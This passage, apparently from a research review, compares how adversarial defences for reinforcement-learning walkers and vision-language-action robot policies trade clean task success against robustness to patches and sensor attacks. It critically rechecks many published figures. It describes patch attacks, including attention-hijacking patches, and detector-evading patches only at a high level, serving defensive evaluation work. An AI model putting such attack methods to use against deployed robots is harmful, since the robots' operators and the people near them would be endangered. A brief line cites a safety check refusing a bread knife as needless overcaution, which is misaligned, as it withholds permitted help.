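| Walker2d | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
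| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, WocaR-RL earns more reward than the regulariser both with and without attacks, so robustness did not require most of the clean reward loss that the regulariser caused there. WocaR-RL still loses 15% of clean reward on HalfCheetah, 7% on Walker2d and 2% on Ant. When Liang and colleagues gave the pessimistic estimate more weight, reward under attack rose and clean reward fell, so a developer still has to choose how to balance the two.

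The comparison is uneven because ATLA used 5 million training steps on the three smaller robots, while WocaR-RL used 2 million. With 2 million steps, ATLA's clean reward on HalfCheetah was only 4,817. Rewards under attack also depend heavily on which attack is used. In 2021 the lowest reward for ATLA on Ant under attack was 3,765, and PA-AD brought it down to 220.

### Is the loss in the task or in the training?

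In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained policies purely to maximise reward under the strongest attack and compared them with policies trained with their own method, BARPO. The cells again give clean reward and lowest attacked reward.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
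| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training lowered clean reward by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues also compute a robustness score, which is the share of reward kept under attack minus one. On Ant, worst-case training scores much higher than BARPO (−0.03 against −0.44), even though BARPO earns more reward both with and without an attack.

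They attribute the loss to training that improves a policy in small steps. A good robust policy may be reachable only through intermediate policies that an attacker could easily defeat. Worst-case training gives those intermediate policies low scores, so it stops at a poor policy that happens to be robust. In a small two-state problem, about a third of all starting policies got stuck this way.

BARPO trains against a milder attacker, which picks the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities instead of the one that most reduces its reward. It also combines robust training with the ordinary training objective. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the milder attacker alone recovered between half and two-thirds of the lost reward, measured without an attack. With both changes, the remaining loss was 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant, and the other two robots had no loss.

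This is good evidence that training caused most of the loss on these tasks. Li and colleagues go further and argue that one policy can be the best both with and without an attack, but they assume that no permitted false observation changes which action is best. The three-state example from 2020 does not satisfy that assumption. This disagreement resembles the one over whether image classes lie far enough apart.

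Li and colleagues also retrained the older methods, and some of the losses in clean reward changed greatly. The table gives each loss as a share of the undefended policy's clean reward in the same study.

| Method and robot | Loss in the earlier study | Loss in Li and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Regulariser, HalfCheetah | 49% | 5% |
| Regulariser, Ant | 25% | 0.3% |
| WocaR-RL, HalfCheetah | 15% | 6% |
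| WocaR-RL, Ant | 2% | 24% |

Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since the undefended HalfCheetah earned 7,117 in the earlier studies and 5,048 in the rerun. Repeating the same reinforcement learning run also produces quite different policies. In the 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies per method and reported the one with the median reward under attack, so its clean reward could have been unusually high or low. The spread they report covers 50 episodes of that one policy, not the differences between training runs. A loss of a few per cent in clean reward in this literature is therefore weak evidence that robust training lowers it.

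### Protecting clean reward during training

A developer could rule out a large clean loss from the start. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) proposes this in a direct form. If $J^*$ is the best achievable clean reward and $J(\pi)$ the clean reward of policy $\pi$, training must first satisfy

$$J^* - J(\pi) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses (here it has nothing to do with the attack budget). Among the policies that qualify, training then looks for the most robust. With a best reward of 3,700 and a tolerance of 100, it would reject a policy that earned 3,500, however robust it was.

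Schott and colleagues instead limit the attacker during training. At every state, the attack must be weak enough that a well-adapted policy can still earn the best worst-case reward plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between that and the best clean reward. If the best worst-case reward is 20 and the best clean reward is 100, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 means the policy can still earn 60. The attack therefore has to be weak on a narrow bridge that the robot must cross, but it can be strong in an open field. They report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ preserve clean performance and give robustness across a wide range of attack strengths.

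Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also use a constraint. They maximise clean reward subject to a limit on how far reward may fall under attack, for example 20%. Whenever a policy exceeds the limit, training puts more weight on robustness. This constraint doesn't protect clean reward, because a policy can meet the limit by earning less when nobody attacks it.

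They tested each policy against 2,328 attackers. The table compares the regulariser at a fixed weight with two constrained methods: RaC-SA, which is built on that regulariser, and RaC-Radial, which adds a second regulariser. Each cell gives the policy's reward without an attack and its lowest reward under attack.

| Robot | Regulariser, fixed weight | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,903 / 3,728 |
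| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 2,617 / 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA earns more reward both with and without attacks. On Walker2d, its clean reward is 6% lower, but its reward under attack is nearly ten times as high. On Hopper it earns less in both conditions, with 36% less clean reward. Andam and colleagues describe the two methods as very close on Hopper, but only their rewards under attack are close. Their table includes no undefended policy, so a reader can't work out how much clean reward any method loses. The limit is also approximate, and RaC-Radial, trained on Hopper with a tolerance of 20%, lost 43% of its reward under attack.

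### Switching between policies

A robot could also keep several policies and use whichever suits the attack it faces. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, trained five policies per robot, each chosen to do well against some attacker that defeats the others. The robot picks a policy at random at the start of each episode, then adjusts that policy's chance of selection according to the episode's reward.

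| Robot | Clean reward | Lowest attacked reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 4,312 |

These figures are higher than WocaR-RL's in both conditions on all four robots. Without an attack, they fall below those of the undefended policies in Liang and colleagues' tests only on HalfCheetah, by 22 points.

However, Liu and colleagues report that the robot needs up to 800 episodes to find the right policy. Their theorem limits the average shortfall, relative to the best of the five policies, to $2H\sqrt{5\ln 5/T}$ after $T$ episodes, where $H$ is the largest possible reward in an episode. After 800 episodes, the bound is still 20% of $H$. A simulated robot can make that many attempts, but a physical one might have a serious fall before completing them. A physical robot would also need a way to measure its own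 reward while working.

### How far the results carry over to physical robots

In these studies, naive adversarial training lowered reward both with and without attacks, while better methods raised reward in both conditions on some tasks. Some of the gains without attacks may come more from weak baselines than from robustness. Undefended Walker2d policies earned about 4,500 in most of these studies, but Liu and colleagues' policies reached 6,319, so ordinary training left a lot of room for improvement. A developer whose undefended robot already works well has less ordinary reward to gain from robust training.

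The attacks also differ from those a camera-guided robot would face. The attacker here makes small changes to a short list of positions and speeds, and Liang and colleagues leave patch attacks to later research. The policies are small, too. Andam and colleagues used policies with two layers of 64 units that, unlike a VLA, learned one task from scratch.

Average reward is also a poor guide to whether a robot is fit for use. A walker whose average is 20% lower may be moving a little more slowly, or it may be falling over in one episode out of five.

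Nobody could test a physical robot this thoroughly. The learned attackers improve by running against the policy repeatedly, and Andam and colleagues needed about 1,400 processor-hours to attack one method on one simulated robot. Tests on hardware will usually involve far fewer and weaker attacks, so they will tend to overstate how well a policy performs under attack.

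## What does adversarial fine-tuning cost vision-language-action models?

Adversarial fine-tuning has usually lowered the clean success rate of vision-language-action models by zero to five percentage points in simulation, although a defence borrowed from another task can lower it by ten. Most researchers haven't measured this effect on physical robots.

### Teaching the image encoder to ignore a patch

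Xu and colleagues fine-tune only a VLA's visual encoder, training it against their own attack, EDPA (Embedding Disruption Patch Attack). EDPA searches for a patch that moves the image's features (the numbers the encoder produces) as far as possible from their clean values and disrupts their match with the instruction's words. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters, but no knowledge of the rest of the model or the robot arm.

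For the defence, the researchers keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and train a second copy, $E$. At each training step, the computer does two things:

1. It takes a batch of clean images and adjusts the current patch so that the patch disrupts their features a little more.
2. It pastes the patch onto the images and adjusts $E$ to reduce

$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2 .$$

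Here $v$ is a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with the patch on it. The left term keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. The right term trains the encoder to produce those same features when a patch is in view. Xu and colleagues weight the two terms equally ($\alpha = 0.5$). Every 1,000 steps they restart the patch from random noise, so the encoder trains on many patches, including half-finished ones.

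The new encoder then replaces the old one, and the rest of the VLA stays the same. The robot runs as fast as before, and the developer needs no new demonstrations because the objective doesn't use actions. But the objective treats all feature errors of a given size alike, even though an error that shifts the apparent edge of a bowl could matter far more to the robot than one that changes the colour of the table.

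The left term protects clean performance directly, but Xu and colleagues point out that the training could still harm it. They place patches without knowing where the objects are, so a patch sometimes covers something the robot needs. The encoder must then infer the hidden object's features from the rest of the scene. It might learn, for example, that the bowl is usually beside the plate, and rely on that pattern even when the bowl is in plain view somewhere else.

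### The cost on each suite

Xu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA, with 500 episodes per suite in each of three runs. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better.

| Suite | Clean, before | Clean, after | EDPA patch, before | EDPA patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 17.9% | 100% | 39.4% |
| Object | 12.0% | 17.3% | 100% | 58.6% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 22.8% | 100% | 73.9% |
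| Long | 48.1% | 49.0% | 100% | 91.2% |

Under attack, the defence raised task success by 60.6 points on Spatial, 41.4 on Object, 26.1 on Goal and 8.8 on Long, an average of 34.2. It also raised success under two older patch attacks designed for OpenVLA, by an average of 19.1 points for one and 36.0 for the other.

Clean failures fell on Goal but rose by an average of 3.3 points on the other three suites. The average rise across all four suites, calculated from these figures, was 1.5 points (the paper reports 1.6).

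The improvement on Goal may not be real. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports that the undefended OpenVLA fails in 20.8% of clean Goal episodes, not 26.9%. Its average failure rates for Xu's defence match those of Xu and colleagues in all twenty places where the two tables overlap, so those figures probably come from the same runs. From the lower starting point, the defence raised the clean failure rate by 2.0 points on Goal and by an average of about 3.5 points, instead of 1.5, across the four suites.

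It isn't obvious which baseline to prefer, because clean success depends on details of the simulation. Watanabe and colleagues measured 64.8% clean success for OpenVLA on the Object suite with shadows and reflections switched on, while Xu and colleagues measured 88.0%. A measured change in clean success is most reliable when the same people test both policies in the same set-up. That favours Xu's own comparison, but the Goal baseline differs by six points between papers, so it is a poor basis for claiming a four-point gain.

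### Borrowing a defence from another task

Fine-tuning each policy separately takes time, so Zhang and colleagues asked whether a developer could reuse a defence. They fine-tuned a policy with Xu's method and subtracted the encoder's old parameters from its new ones. They then added these small differences, which they call a defence update, to the encoder parameters of a policy for a different suite. This makes sense only because all the encoders for a given model began as the same pretrained network, so each parameter has a counterpart in the others.

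The Spatial update alone had cost a Goal policy 4.2 points of clean success. To improve on this, Zhang and colleagues combined the Spatial update with one from the Object suite. The two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Much of each therefore cancels or dilutes when the two are averaged. The original updates had an average length of 10.6, but their mean $\bar\Delta$ had a length of just 7.8. The researchers stretched the mean back to the original length $r$:

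$$\Delta = \frac{r}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta ,$$

which multiplied it by about 1.35. They tested the result on three models. One was π0, which generates its movements by a different method from OpenVLA's. None of the policies had any adversarial training on its own suite, and the attack was a fixed one.

| Model and suite | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
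|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% | 97.2% | 22.2% | 95.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% | 92.4% | 10.0% | 79.4% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% | 92.8% | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% | 75.8% | 32.8% | 71.4% |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered π0's clean success on the Long suite by 5.2 points and raised its success under attack by 38.6. On those figures, the defended policy would complete more tasks overall only if the robot met the patch in more than about 12% of its episodes. With the same recipe, OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal suite gained 73.2 points under attack with no measured loss in clean success, so the defence would be worth having there even if attacks were very rare.

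Zhang and colleagues also report results for policies they adversarially fine-tuned for their own suite and for policies that received only the Spatial update.

| Source of the defence | Lowest clean cost | Highest clean cost | Average over the six policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the policy's own suite | 0.6 points | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Spatial and Object updates combined | 0.0 points | 5.2 points | 2.2 points |
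| Spatial update alone | 3.0 points | 10.0 points | 6.6 points |

Most of the drops in clean success in the first row are small enough that each could be due to chance. But clean success fell in all six comparisons, which would happen only about one time in 64 if fine-tuning had no effect. One of the six, OpenVLA on Goal, would be a gain if measured against Xu's baseline. I therefore think Xu's method does reduce clean success, by perhaps one to three points on these suites.

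The left term in Xu's objective probably explains why borrowed updates reduce ordinary task success more. It limited changes to the features of clean Spatial images during fine-tuning, but not to those of Goal or Long images. Combining two updates may help by diluting the changes that suit only one suite.

### Doubling the update

In tests on OpenVLA-OFT, Zhang and colleagues also varied the scale of the combined update. A scale of 1 gives the average of the two updates, and a scale of 2 gives their sum.

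| Scale | Goal, clean | Goal, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 76.6% | 90.4% | 62.0% |
| 1.35 | 97.2% | 95.4% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 54.4% |

Scaling the update by 2 instead of 1.35 lowered both clean and attacked success on both suites. On Long, the doubled update still raised attacked success from 10.0% to 54.4%, so a developer who tried only that update and measured only attacked success would be pleased with it, even though clean success fell by 16.4 points.

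The Goal suite is an even better example of what a score under attack can hide. Scales 1 and 2 differ by only 2.4 points under attack, which could be chance. Without an attack, the defended policy failed in 27 of 500 episodes at scale 1 and 68 at scale 2, compared with 14 for the undefended policy.

Oddly, the plain average reduces clean success more than the longer update at a scale of 1.35 does, though some of that difference may be chance. The researchers set the scale from the lengths of the updates, not from the test results. They also tried 1.25 and 1.41, which gave slightly lower success under attack, and they don't claim that 1.35 is the best value.

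### New patches and other attacks

When Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against each defended policy, the gains from the combined update shrank too.

| OpenVLA-OFT policy | Attacked success, fixed patches | Attacked success, new patches |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, fine-tuned on its own suite | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, combined update | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, fine-tuned on its own suite | 85.2% | 43.8% |
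| Long, combined update | 79.4% | 46.6% |

On Long, the combined update raised success under attack by 69.4 points, but by only 36.6 in an adaptive test. Zhang and colleagues don't report an adaptive test on π0. If π0's gain on Long shrank in the same proportion, from 39 points to about 20, patches would have to appear in about 20% of episodes for the gain to offset the 5.2-point loss in clean success.

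A different kind of attack can remove the gain altogether. AGSD (Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption), from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, exploits a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to an action. An AGSD patch shifts those weights onto itself, so the gripper and the object to be picked up have little effect on what the policy does.

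With OpenVLA on the Goal suite, Xu's defence kept success at 60.4% under EDPA patches but only 2.8% under AGSD patches, and it lowered success in ordinary episodes by 2.0 points. The combined update had 2.0% success under AGSD and lowered success in ordinary episodes by 4.8 points. That loss is larger than its gain under AGSD, so a robot would complete fewer tasks with the combined update than without it, even if it met an AGSD patch in half its episodes.

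The 60.4% figure is uncertain. For the same model, suite, defence and type of attack, Xu and colleagues reported 26.1%, and the paper on AGSD repeats that figure. Zhang and colleagues used patches optimised against the undefended policy, while Xu and colleagues don't specify which encoder they made theirs for. If they made new patches for the defended encoder, that would explain a large part of the gap. Whichever figure is right, the protection hardly carries over to AGSD.

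### Defences that report almost no clean cost

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* proposes a defence called SARF that targets attention directly. Like Xu's method, SARF keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains only the visual encoder. Its objective has three terms. The first makes the policy distribute its attention over a patched image as the original does over the clean one. The second, called feature anchoring, keeps the encoder's features pointing in the same direction as the original's. The third preserves the relations between the parts of the image that matter for the instruction.

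On OpenVLA, SARF raised the failure rate without an attack by 0.2 percentage points on Spatial, Object and Goal and by 0.4 points on Long. Average success under attack rose from 0% to 71.4%, measured with new AGSD patches that the researchers optimised against the defended model.

They then removed one term at a time and retested on the Spatial suite:

| Version | Clean failures | Failures under AGSD |
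|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 14.2% | 100% |
| Full SARF | 14.4% | 17.0% |
| Without feature anchoring | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Without the attention term | 14.2% | 87.5% |

Without feature anchoring, the defence still gained 62.8 points under attack, more than Xu's method gained against its own attack on any suite. But the robot's failure rate without an attack more than doubled. This suggests that how much fine-tuning harms performance without an attack depends heavily on what the training objective protects, which supports the view that much of the loss comes from training methods rather than the task.

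*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) adds a fourth term to this defence, which makes attention move from one moment to the next as it does in the original model. Failures without an attack rose by 0.1 points on each of the four suites, and average success under newly optimised patches reached 74.1%.

These two results look like robustness with almost no loss of ordinary task success, but I'd want to see another group repeat them. Yin and Zhang also co-wrote the SARF paper and the study of transferred defences, so the three papers aren't independent. Clean scores also rise by exactly 0.1 points on every suite, and two tests of one unchanged policy would usually differ by more than that, since the reported spread for these scores is between 0.4 and 2.0 points. Some figures in *VLAGuard* also need checking. It lists a 43.9% failure rate for Xu's defence on the Object suite under one attack, but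 Xu's table gives that figure for another. It also reports 31.6% clean failures without feature anchoring for LIBERO as a whole, while the SARF paper reports the same figure for the Spatial suite. If it is an average over all four suites, removing feature anchoring lowers clean success by about 8 points, not 17.

Other groups have also reported small drops in ordinary task success when defending against different threats. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes RobustVLA, the defence that matched an ordinary policy on a physical arm when there was no disturbance. RobustVLA trains π0 to cope with disturbances to its images, instructions, surroundings and actions. At each step, an algorithm chooses the type of input disturbance that seems most damaging, though it occasionally tries the others. The training also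 adds worst-case noise to the demonstrated actions. As in TRADES, the ordinary training loss stays in the objective throughout.

In simulation, RobustVLA lowered clean success from 96.0% to 95.5% and raised average success across 17 kinds of disturbance from 62.6% to 76.6%. When Guo and colleagues trained on randomly chosen disturbances instead, clean success fell to 94.8% and average success under disturbance was slightly lower than with no defence. The 17 disturbances don't include optimised patches, so these results don't show how RobustVLA would perform against EDPA or AGSD.

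In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues defend VLAs against interference with their sensors. An attacker might blind a camera with a laser, blur its image with ultrasound or inject a spoken command into a microphone. The researchers train a policy on clean data first, then mix in simulated attacks. They report that the defended models became more robust and maintained their performance on clean data.

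### Gains on both counts

A few methods have raised success both in clean trials and under attack. The best evidence comes from the version of Watanabe's spotlight defence that leaves hue unchanged. It produced large gains with SmolVLA on red and blue balls, and Watanabe and colleagues also tested it on a second model, π0.5. On the same colour task, π0.5's clean success rose from 47.5% to 51.3%, and its success under the spotlight rose from 18.8% to 55.0%. The clean gain is only three trials in 80, but there's no sign of a loss. In a harder test with SmolVLA, where the robot had to tell red from pink, this version succeeded in 82.5% of clean trials, compared with 50.0% for the version that also altered hue.

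*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) studies VLAs that improve by reinforcement learning after their initial training. This training uses an actor network, which chooses the robot's movements, and a critic network, which estimates how well the robot is doing and is not used after training. When the researchers altered the images that the actor received, its actions varied widely, training collapsed, and the policy never got beyond its starting performance. When they altered only the critic's images, every policy did at least as well in unfamiliar conditions as one trained without alterations, and most also did better in familiar ones. These were ordinary image alterations, not attacks, but the result suggests that developers can lose a lot of ordinary skill by disturbing the wrong part of the training process, much as naive adversarial training ruined the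 simulated walkers.

The table below compares the defences with published clean and attacked figures. The attacks differ, so the last-but-one column can't rank them.

| Defence | Model and test | Clean success | Success under attack or disturbance | Physical robot tested clean with the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, four suites | 74.7% to 73.3% | 0% to 34.2% | No physical test |
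| *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* | OpenVLA, four suites | 76.8% to 76.5% | 0% to 71.4% | No |
| Yin and Zhang | OpenVLA, four suites | 76.8% to 76.7% | 0% to 74.1% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, combined update | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal and Long, new patches | 95.2% to 94.8% | 16.1% to 63.9% | No |
| Guo and colleagues | π0, four suites | 96.0% to 95.5% | 62.6% to 76.6% | Yes |
| Watanabe and colleagues, hue unchanged | SmolVLA, real red and blue balls | 78.8% to 95.0% | 21.3% to 88.8% | Yes |

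Nearly all the simulated figures come from LIBERO, which can miss a lost ability if its tasks don't require it. That happened with colour in the first version of Watanabe's defence. Policies with several cameras may have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen, *Does Adversarial Training Improve Generalization in Multi-View VLAs?*, which identifies a failure called view collapse under adversarial training. The name suggests that the policy stops using one of its views properly. If so, it could lose clean success only on tasks that need more than one view. Evaluators could check for this by blanking out each camera in turn, just as Watanabe and colleagues removed colour.

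### What the physical tests leave out

Zhang and colleagues also tested transferred defences on a real arm running π0. Each policy received updates from two other tasks, and the robot made 100 attempts at each task in each condition. The last column is my calculation of the largest drop in clean success consistent with the other figures, assuming that a patch never helps the robot.

| Task | Undefended, clean | Undefended, printed patch | Defended, printed patch | Largest possible clean cost |
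|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 55% | 27 points |
| Open drawer | 70% | 22% | 47% | 23 points |
| Stack cube | 64% | 18% | 41% | 23 points |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 40% | 16 points |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 45.8% | 22 points |

The defence more than doubled average success under attack. But the researchers report no trials of the defended robot without the patch, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 22-point shortfall comes from the patch and how much from the defence.

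The missing measurement is not evidence of a loss. In simulation, π0 lost 1.0 point on Goal and 5.2 on Long after the same kind of transfer, so a physical loss anywhere near 22 points seems unlikely. However, simulation is an imperfect guide, as the tests of Watanabe's first defence showed.

Yin and Zhang ran 2,000 physical trials across five tasks, but they also left out trials of the defended robot without a patch. The undefended robot succeeded in 71.6% of clean trials, and the defended one in 67.4% of trials with a patch in view. If the defended robot does at least as well without a patch as with one, the defence lowers clean success by at most about 4 points on average.

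Zhang and colleagues would have needed another 400 trials to test the defended robot without a patch, at 100 trials per task. Yin and Zhang would have needed another 500 at the same rate.

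## Do defences that act while the robot runs avoid the cost?

Fine-tuning changes the policy itself, so it can remove a skill for good. Other defences leave the policy's parameters alone and act on its inputs or outputs while the robot runs. Some cover suspicious parts of the camera image, and others check a plan before the robot carries it out. An operator who switches such a defence off gets the original robot back. While the defence is on, it can still lower clean success in four ways:

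- It can raise a false alarm, for example by treating the glare on a baking tray as an adversarial patch.
- It can hide useful scenery. If it covers the glare, it may also cover the handle that the robot was about to grasp.
- It can cause a delay. If a check takes three seconds, a cup on a conveyor belt will have moved past the gripper.
- It can stop the robot needlessly, as when someone asks for the bread knife and a safety check refuses because knives are dangerous.

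### Comparing the arm with its image

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) built a detector that uses sensors in the robot's joints. These sensors measure the arm's position without the camera, so a patch can't change their readings. They found that patches which work across many tasks disturb how the model represents the robot itself. Some patches create features like those of a second arm, and others suppress the features of the real one.

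The detector divides each camera frame into small squares and compares two estimates of where the arm is:

1. From the joint readings, the arm's shape and the camera's position, the computer works out which squares should contain the wrist and gripper.
2. It scores how far the model's features for each square resemble the robot rather than the background, using statistics from 1,000 clean frames per suite.
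3. It turns the scores into weights $\pi_k$ that add up to 1, and calculates the discrepancy

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2} ,$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from square $k$ to the nearest square that should contain the robot. If all the weight lies on the real arm, $D$ is zero. If half of it lies on a patch ten squares away, $D$ is about 7.

When $D$ passes a threshold, the computer finds which squares, other than those that should contain the arm, contributed most to $D$. It then hides them from the model one at a time until $D$ falls below the threshold or the computer reaches a set limit.

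The table shows the number of episodes completed out of 100, without an attack and under a patch called VLA-Hijack.

| Policy and suite | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 78 | 79 | 0 | 64 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 73 | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 68 | 65 | 1 | 70 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53 | 55 | 7 | 42 |
| π0, Spatial | 95 | 94 | 12 | 84 |
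| π0, Object | 95 | 94 | 25 | 97 |
| π0, Goal | 93 | 94 | 40 | 94 |
| π0, Long | 85 | 85 | 8 | 82 |

OpenVLA completed 272 of 400 clean episodes both with and without the defence, and π0 completed 367 with it and 368 without. These results don't suggest a loss, but a hundred episodes per suite are too few to rule out one of a few percentage points. Across eight attacks on OpenVLA, the defence raised average success from 0–5% to 60–65%.

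### What the false alarms do

Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold without using any attacks, by pasting patches of random noise onto clean images and choosing a value at which fewer than 5% of these images raised an alarm. On ordinary clean frames, the false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% for OpenVLA and 0.9% for π0, and was at most 3.0% on every suite.

These rates are per frame, and OpenVLA chooses a new action for every frame. At the 2.8% rate on the Spatial suite, an episode of 100 frames would contain about three false alarms. If the alarms were independent, 94% of such episodes would contain at least one. A defence that stopped the robot at the first alarm would therefore interrupt nearly every clean episode. This defence hides some squares for a single action and checks again at the next frame, which is probably why clean success held up.

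The detector also has to cope with harmless changes. When the researchers altered the lighting and background, a random attacked frame had a higher discrepancy than a random clean one at least 90% of the time for every combination of model, suite and attack. This measures only the ranking of the frames. If a dimmer room doubled the discrepancy of every frame, the ranking would stay the same, but many more clean frames would exceed the fixed threshold. The paper doesn't give the false-alarm rate or the clean success rate in the changed conditions.

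A knocked camera is a harder case, because the computer then looks for the arm in the wrong place. The detector distinguished frames from a camera turned by five degrees from ordinary ones about 95% of the time. The researchers present this as a useful extra, and an operator would want to know that the camera had moved. But hiding parts of the image is the wrong response when the camera is crooked and nobody has attacked the robot.

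An attacker who knows about the detector can try to keep $D$ low while optimising the patch. In tests with one type of attack on OpenVLA's Spatial suite, patches that evaded detection did little more damage than random noise. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that a patch could instead change how the model represents the target object without changing the robot's own features, and the detector would miss it.

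They also tested the defence on a physical arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. Without the defence, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials and 5 of 20 trials with a patch in view. With the defence on, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the patch. They ran no clean trials with the defence on. If the patch never helps the defended robot, these figures imply that the defence lowers the success rate in clean trials by at most 15 percentage points.

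### When there is no patch to cover

That assumption is doubtful for a defence that searches for patches. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries small edits to the image, such as greying a region, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the unchanged policy on each edited image. It favours edits that draw the policy's attention away from the suspicious region and make the policy more certain of its action. If no edit passes the checks, the defence leaves the image alone.

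On OpenVLA, average clean success over the four LIBERO suites fell only from 68.75% to 67.5%, or one episode in 80. But success fell by 20 points on the Long suite and rose by an average of five points on the other three. The researchers also tested two harmless patches, a plain grey square and the adversarial patch with its pixels shuffled. The table gives the results for the Long suite.

| Long suite | Undefended | Defended |
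|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Grey square | 32 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Shuffled patch | 26 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Adversarial patch | 0 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

The defence halved the number of completed episodes across the three harmless conditions, from 68 of 140 to 34. A drop from ten successes to six could easily be chance on its own, but completions fell in all three conditions. The patched episodes reuse the same 20 starting arrangements, so they provide less evidence than 120 episodes with different arrangements would. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long action sequences may amplify small errors in the editing.

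The defended robot did better with the adversarial patch in view (38%) than in any of the harmless conditions (18% to 30%). This might be chance too, but a plausible explanation is that the edits mostly land on the patch when there is one, and otherwise land on scenery the robot may need.

A score under attack would therefore have been misleading. If the patch never helped, the defence could have lowered clean success on the Long suite by at most 50 − 38 = 12 points, but it lowered it by 20. The 15-point limit for the robot with the duck could be wrong for the same reason. Evaluators of this kind of defence need clean trials and trials with harmless objects that look a little like patches, such as stickers, labels and patterned cloths.

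### Delay that the simulator doesn't count

LIBERO limits an episode by the number of actions, and the simulation pauses while the policy computes the next one. A slow defence can therefore leave clean success unchanged in simulation but make a physical robot fail.

RECLAIM roughly doubles the average time per action under attack, from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most actions still take 263 milliseconds, about as long as with no defence, but every twentieth action takes 5.9 seconds because the computer compares possible edits. A Long episode that used all 520 steps would contain 26 of these pauses and last nearly five minutes instead of a little over two. During one pause, a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres a second would carry an object 59 centimetres.

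Older patch removers that rely on a second image model are slower still. Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 2.4 seconds per action for PAD, even after speeding it up, and 6.3 seconds for APEX.

A designer can keep the delay short by running a fast check all the time and the slow steps only after an alarm. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence against backdoors, works this way. Its monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to clean queries that took the policy a little over 100 milliseconds. The delay on clean runs then depends again on the false-alarm rate, because every false alarm triggers the slow steps. Wang, Xu and Li call their detector lightweight but give no timings. After an alarm, the detector has to run the image through the encoder repeatedly, including 16 noisy copies to find the suspicious squares.

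Designers could also reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row, but the robot would keep moving under the attacker's influence in the meantime. Wu and colleagues tested a module, trained on attacked images, that takes over to help the robot recover. When it took over after one batch of actions, the robot recovered in 41% to 49% of episodes on the Long suite and 85% to 88% on Goal, depending on the training method. The robot recovered substantially less often with every method when the module took over after five batches.

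### Certifying what the robot does

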